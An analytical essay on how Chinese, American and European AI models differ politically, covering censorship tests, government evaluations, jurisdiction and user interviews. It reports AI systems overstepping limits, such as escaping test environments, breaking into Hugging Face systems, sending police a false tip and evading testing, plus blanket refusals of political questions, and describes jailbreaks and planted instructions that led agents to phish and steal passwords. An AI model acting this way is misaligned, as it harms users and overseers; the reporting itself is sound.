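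The clearest exception comes from Mistral, a company based in Paris. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested models that European companies offer to their customers. When asked in Chinese about camps in Xinjiang, Mistral Medium gave 70 answers, and 69 of them denied that the camps existed. It never denied this in French or English. Mistral Large 4 also refused requests in Chinese to write a tribute to the victims of Tiananmen, sometimes citing Chinese law as the reason. This is one commentator's test, with only ten answers in French and English, but a difference of this size is unlikely to be chance. Someone who chose Mistral to avoid Chinese censorship could still encounter it when writing in Chinese.

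### Who decides what is neutral

A Chinese official could object that these tests treat a Western liberal view as neutral. Vals AI's definition is open to this objection because it uses a liberal-democratic standard to assess praise of the Chinese government. Aleph Alpha's idea of balance also reflects the views of whoever designed the scoring. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Buyl's colleague Tijl De Bie as saying that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". Their team therefore mapped differences between models without calling any model biased.

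The objection matters most for claims about a single model. Suppose three models score 0.4, -0.2 and -0.6 for pro-China lean. If a critic puts the neutral point at -0.4 instead of 0, the scores become 0.8, 0.2 and -0.2, and the second model changes from critical of China to favourable towards it. As with the constants in Hofstede's formula, the gaps between the models stay the same, so the objection doesn't affect the finding that Chinese models usually rank above others.

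But a different choice of questions could change the gaps. A test only on subjects that embarrass Beijing will show little about how American models handle subjects that embarrass Washington. A strength of Lim and Röttger's design is that it took its American issues from the Chinese press. Bladon and Bent's stories about clashes between countries also avoid a liberal standard, because a model counts as neutral if it sides with each country equally often when their roles are reversed. By that measure, post-training moved all three Western models against China, so models from American and French companies are not a neutral baseline either.

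The studies would be easier to interpret if they reported questions of fact separately from questions that depend on political philosophy. Whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989 is a question of fact, while whether China's system is more democratic than France's depends partly on what one means by democracy. A model that denies the killings or refuses to discuss them is failing to answer a factual question rather than expressing different values, and a Chinese scoring panel free to speak openly would also have to mark it wrong.

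### Culture or state control?

The evidence suggests that Chinese models' political answers come more from law and state control than from a general Chinese outlook. Such an outlook should also appear in their answers about family and morality, but Haslett and colleagues found those answers closer to Americans'. The political lean is strongest on subjects the government restricts, and the pattern of refusals matches the government's fear of organised crowds. In Bladon and Bent's study, Qwen 2.5 sided with China over Japan at odds of about 80 to 1, but over Venezuela at only 3 to 1, a difference that seems to reflect foreign policy more than culture.

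Chinese developers also have cultural aims. China Media Project (2025) describes two Chinese tests, CMMLU and C-Eval, that cover Chinese literature, traditional medicine and traffic rules, subjects that foreign tests neglect. It distinguishes testing such knowledge from training a model to meet the political needs of the party-state. Both aims can appear in the same test. CMMLU also has a section on security, with questions about China's armaments and American military strategy.

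Not every official-sounding answer is imposed by the state. Many Chinese people sincerely believe that Taiwan belongs to China, and a model that repeats this may be giving its users the answer they would give themselves. Censorship makes it hard to tell how many users agree, because it removes dissent from the text that models learn from. Chinese law also cannot directly explain why American or French models become more favourable to Beijing in Chinese, though state media in their training text may be part of the reason.

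No law required Meta or Google to train models that side against China, and several of the models in these studies predate the 2025 order. American models' political lean more likely comes from English-language training text, the people who rate answers and the customers the companies want to please, which is closer to what people mean by culture. The labels "Western" and "Eastern" thus make two different kinds of influence look alike. "Trained to comply with Chinese rules" describes the main influence on Chinese models' political answers more accurately than "Eastern" does.

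## The labels in the rivalry between the United States and China

Comparisons between Chinese and American models interested mainly researchers until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The model rivalled the best American ones, and anyone could download it. The press reported that it cost $5.6 million to train, a small fraction of what American companies were spending. A week after the release, the US chip company Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI would need so many of its chips.

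Some American commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes Shyam Sankar of Palantir, a company that sells data software to the US military, telling stock analysts that "we are at war with China". She also cautions that nobody had independently confirmed the $5.6 million figure and that it probably covered only one pretraining run.

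*The Battle of Narratives*, a commentary published by RSIS in Singapore in March 2025, describes the two sides' positions on DeepSeek. Western critics objected that DeepSeek censored its answers and might expose users' data to the Chinese government. Its supporters replied that Western models have ideological biases too, and that DeepSeek simply reflects a different cultural and political context. This reply makes the effects of Chinese law sound like a national outlook.

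Moonshot's Kimi K3 caused similar anxiety in July 2026. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

### "Democratic" and "adversary" AI

American companies and officials often describe the competition as one between political systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in the Washington Post in July 2024 that a democratic vision of AI had to prevail over an authoritarian one. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has spoken of "American vs. adversary AI".

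"Democratic" here mostly describes the country a company comes from. OpenAI, not American voters, decides how ChatGPT answers a question about abortion or Taiwan. Povolny points out that authoritarian governments and private companies both make opaque decisions about what people can learn from a model. Defenders of the term reply that people harmed by a company in a democracy can go to court. She doubts that this helps much when President Trump threatens to ignore federal judges. His threats are a good reason to worry about limits on the president, but a weaker reason to think that American courts can't restrain a company.

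In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. CAISI must also assess how widely foreign models have spread and whether "adversary" systems contain security flaws or serve as tools of foreign influence.

### What the US government's tests found

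CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them.

The largest differences were in safety. CAISI made overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreaking technique, a way of getting round a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, and the American models complied with 8%. CAISI also tested models as agents by planting instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the DeepSeek agents sent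 phishing emails and stole passwords.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. However, CAISI had tested models from only one Chinese company, DeepSeek, so its results couldn't support a conclusion about Alibaba or Moonshot, let alone about foreign models from countries such as France. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. NIST's summary gives no figure for misleading US government narratives, so this result can't show which models are more neutral overall.

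CAISI found that one American model matched the best DeepSeek model's performance for 35% less on average. Yet in November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, named cost as one of the main reasons American companies adopt Chinese models. Prices may have changed in the intervening year, and the cost of completing benchmark tasks, which CAISI measured, may differ from what a company pays to run a model it has adapted for itself.

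In July 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It includes a test of whether a model given a software vulnerability can build a complete exploit, meaning a working attack on it. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the agencies didn't name.

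On September 17, CAISI reported that another Chinese model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far. An Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that it could build complete exploits on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and while CAISI's assessment supports the finding about GLM-5.3's abilities, the bypass rates come only from Anthropic.

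Lutnick gave DeepSeek's weakness as a reason not to rely on foreign AI, and within a year the House committees were warning about Zhipu's strength. The two warnings are compatible, because a model can be good at attacking software and bad at refusing requests to do it. But a government that treats both weakness and strength as reasons to avoid Chinese models should explain what result would reassure it.

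American models undergo government tests too, but the rules for those tests are harder to check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that in August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but had not released it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework holds American models to the standards that CAISI applies to Chinese ones.

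### Chinese replies

The Chinese government has rejected the distillation accusations and dismissed some warnings about AI as "fearmongering". According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the government sees calls to slow development as an attempt to hold China back.

Chinese state media have replied to the wider criticism. Global Times' *Western vilification won't slow growth of China's AI* (2026) argues that Western countries kept AI expensive and fear losing their advantage to Chinese models that poorer countries can afford. It reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and cites a Chinese ministry's count of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide. These figures are good evidence that developers want Chinese models, but they don't address concerns about security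 or censorship. The House committees also stress the models' popularity, which is what worries them.

In a report, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the US government to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* replied in an introduction to its translation of the report, which appeared on the Chinese news site Huxiu as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The journal called the report a product of confrontational thinking. It also argued that the United States can use widely adopted technology as a weapon, citing American restrictions on software in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine.

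The Chinese replies also rely on national labels. *Global Times* presents models from competing companies as the achievement of a single Chinese approach, and *Wenhua Zongheng* welcomes them as a challenge to American dominance. Both object to how Americans judge Chinese AI, but they also treat it as a national product.

### Treating a country as one actor

Other critics reject the national framing itself. Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak do so in their introduction to a series of essays for the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. They complain that writers often treat China as a monolith and contrast its state with the "democratic West". They think this hides disagreement within China, such as gig workers' complaints about their conditions and public debate about facial recognition. They add that talk of a "values war" between China and the United States implies that other countries have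 no values of their own.

One way to test this criticism is to replace a country's name with the name of whoever acted. The House committees' report states that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". But the distillation accusations are against companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, which compete with one another. If the report named those companies instead of Beijing, it would need further evidence to blame the government.

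Other claims in the same report pass this test. According to the committees, the State Council, China's cabinet, called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state funds have invested in leading developers. Here the government is a real actor with a stated policy. The criticism therefore applies to careless claims about what "China" intends, but not to specific claims about Chinese law or state support.

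Whittaker and colleagues also argue that people use the rivalry to protect American technology companies, by claiming that any restriction on them would let China export "authoritarian social values". Their introduction doesn't name anyone who has made this claim, so readers can't tell how common it is. Povolny complains that the reaction to DeepSeek shifted attention from responsible oversight to outpacing China. A particular rule might slow American developers down, but showing this requires evidence of the rule's effects on them, not just the fact that their rivals are Chinese.

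### Companies or civilisations?

Povolny thinks it is worth asking whose values a model reflects, but she objects to presenting the contest as a clash of civilisations because she thinks it is mainly about profit. Her evidence is that AI executives have allied themselves with the Trump administration, which can justify spending on their industry as a matter of national security. She mentions Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure.

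She also tested Google's Gemini in January 2025. It listed human rights abuses by Xi Jinping but refused to answer similar questions about Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. By the time she published her article, it refused questions about any political figure. One person's trial can't establish how often American models do this, but it illustrates that a company can restrict political answers without a censorship law and can change those restrictions quickly.

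Anthropic may gain customers if companies distrust GLM-5.3. That is a reason to check its warning that the model's safeguards are easy to bypass, but not to reject it, since the warning may still be true.

The models' own answers are better evidence against a clash of civilisations, because they are similar on moral surveys and differ mainly on the Chinese government's policies. Disagreement about Taiwan's status, for example, doesn't divide East from West, since many Taiwanese reject Beijing's position.

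### Techno-Orientalist images

At a University of Michigan panel on DeepSeek, Tara Fickle, who teaches Asian American studies, described techno-Orientalism as a habit of associating East Asia with exotic, futuristic and dehumanising technology. She thinks Americans project their own fears about surveillance and automation onto China. Another panellist, the writer Jeff Yang, saw a double standard in the American reaction, because people in Silicon Valley admire rapid change at home but find it threatening in China.

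The panel also discussed the harm such images can do. Ian Shin, who teaches American culture at the university, recalled that two white men killed Vincent Chin in the 1980s, when many Americans feared that Japanese carmakers were overtaking American ones. Chin was a Chinese American with no connection to the Japanese car industry. Yang said that fear of Chinese technology similarly exposes Asian Americans to suspicion and surveillance.

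To establish a double standard in press coverage, researchers would have to compare how journalists describe the same practice by American and Chinese companies. The panel made no such comparison, but individual articles fit Fickle's description. In October 2026, Phillip Inman warned in the Guardian against cheap Chinese AI. According to a summary by the Indian news agency IANS, *Why nations need to be wary of China’s cheap AI* (2026), he also compared China's growing fleet of warships with Japan's in the 1930s. The fleet has no bearing on whether a chatbot is safe, but Inman also described DeepSeek's privacy policy, and readers can check that part of his argument however alarming the rest of the article is.

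### Judging safety by origin

According to the policy for its online chatbot, DeepSeek stores personal data in China and may disclose it to Chinese authorities. Inman also cited Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, who thought it reasonable to assume that the Chinese state could see what people type into the chatbot. Inman concluded that Britain should reject cheap Chinese AI, "better tame US AI" and support British and EU suppliers.

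China Daily's *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026) replied on October 19. China Daily is owned by the state, and the Chinese government wants foreigners to use Chinese models, so the newspaper has an interest in the dispute. Li Yang argues in the article that safety concerns should rest on technical evidence, and lists incidents involving American models: OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and Gemini gained access to three real companies' systems during security testing.

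These incidents are good reasons not to assume that American models are safe. But Li leaves out similar cases involving Chinese models. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026), for example, reports that Kimi K3 escaped from a British government test environment. A list of incidents also can't show which models are safer, because it doesn't show how often each one misbehaves when people use it in the same way. CAISI's jailbreaking test did compare models under the same conditions, and DeepSeek's did much worse, so buyers who follow Li's advice to judge by evidence will find some that counts against Chinese models.

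Li also exaggerates the disagreement. Someone who wants Britain to tame American AI doesn't regard it as "virtuous". Li has a stronger point about data. An organisation can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, where DeepSeek's policy for its online chatbot doesn't apply. To use a closed American model, the organisation would have to send its data to OpenAI or another provider.

### The case from jurisdiction

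A company must obey its country's laws whatever values its models express. Defenders of national labels can therefore accept every finding that Chinese and American models are culturally alike and still care where a model comes from.

The House committees spent seven months studying how American companies use Chinese models, using documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. They concluded that the models' developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". They compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

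The case rests partly on legal duties and partly on supply. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and developers who offer chatbots in China must follow the country's content rules. On supply, the committees report that new licences require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate agreements. The Chinese government has also considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models in response to American restrictions, according to a Polish report, Spider's Web's *Zachód uzależnił się od taniej technologii z Chin* (2026).

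Running a downloaded model outside China removes some of these risks but not others:

| Risk | What it depends on | If a company outside China runs the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities obtain users' data | Who runs the service, and where | Mostly disappears |
| Political restrictions in the answers | How the developer trained the model | Remains unless someone retrains the model |
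| Criminals use the model for attacks | The model's abilities and safeguards | Remains, since criminals can download it too |
| New versions become costly or unavailable | The developer and its government | The existing copy still works, but may become outdated |

The third risk has the least to do with jurisdiction. The House committees cite a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. An equally capable American open-weight model with equally weak safeguards could have served the same purpose.

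The comparison with Huawei is also imperfect. A downloaded model keeps working without its maker's support, while network equipment often needs it. But the committees point out that a model is harder to find than equipment, because developers can alter it, rename it and build it into other products. Replacing it can take months.

For buyers in other countries, the argument from jurisdiction applies to American companies too. *Wenhua Zongheng*'s example of Russia shows that the US government can cut off foreign customers, and Anthropic already bans commercial use of Claude in China. An Indian bank that depends on either country's models takes on a supply risk. The bank may reasonably judge one government more likely than the other to act against it, but that is a judgement about the governments rather than their models.

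Defenders can also answer Li's demand for evidence. The House committees warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. If so, a model's origin is itself evidence about it. Suppose a buyer believes that 2% of models from one country and 0.2% from another contain a deliberately hidden flaw. If a test finds half of these flaws and never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model that passes has a flaw is about 1% for the first country and 0.1% for the second, so origin still matters. If the test instead finds 99% of flaws, the chances fall to about 0.02% and 0.002%, which most buyers could ignore.

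The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. A model's origin deserves more weight when tests are poor and when there is good reason to suspect a particular government or company. Better tests would make origin less important for judging hidden flaws, but no test can show whether a model's maker will change the licence next year.

### How some Chinese users see the models

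Users in China make similar judgements about American companies. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, Chen Qu and Wilfred Yang Wang report interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai between January and March 2025. Seventeen strongly preferred Chinese tools such as DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Doubao to American ones such as ChatGPT. Few gave technical reasons, and many spoke as if AI had a nationality. One said of a Chinese model, "it's 'ours'". A teacher compared choosing Doubao to supporting her own team.

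Some of their reasons concerned jurisdiction rather than culture. An office worker wanted her data to stay in China, where she would at least know how to complain if something went wrong. A graduate student preferred DeepSeek because ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. But when she wanted to complain about her university, she trusted ChatGPT more, because the Chinese government wouldn't learn what she had written. A lawyer found that Chinese models gave only stock answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered specific criticisms.

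Twenty interviews can show that some people reason in these ways, but not how common each view is. Even if the researchers had chosen 20 Shanghai users at random, the true share preferring Chinese tools could plausibly have been anywhere from 62% to 97%. They instead recruited participants through community contacts and an open call online, so the margin of error could be even larger. People in Shanghai may also differ from those in smaller cities or the countryside.

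The timing may also have affected the answers, because the interviews began in the month that DeepSeek released R1, when national pride in Chinese AI was probably unusually high. Access could have influenced them too, since ChatGPT isn't officially available in mainland China and some people may prefer the tools they can use most easily. In a larger survey, researchers could ask each person which model they would choose for work, for personal advice and for criticising an official. The graduate student's answers suggest that many people might not choose the same country's model for all three.
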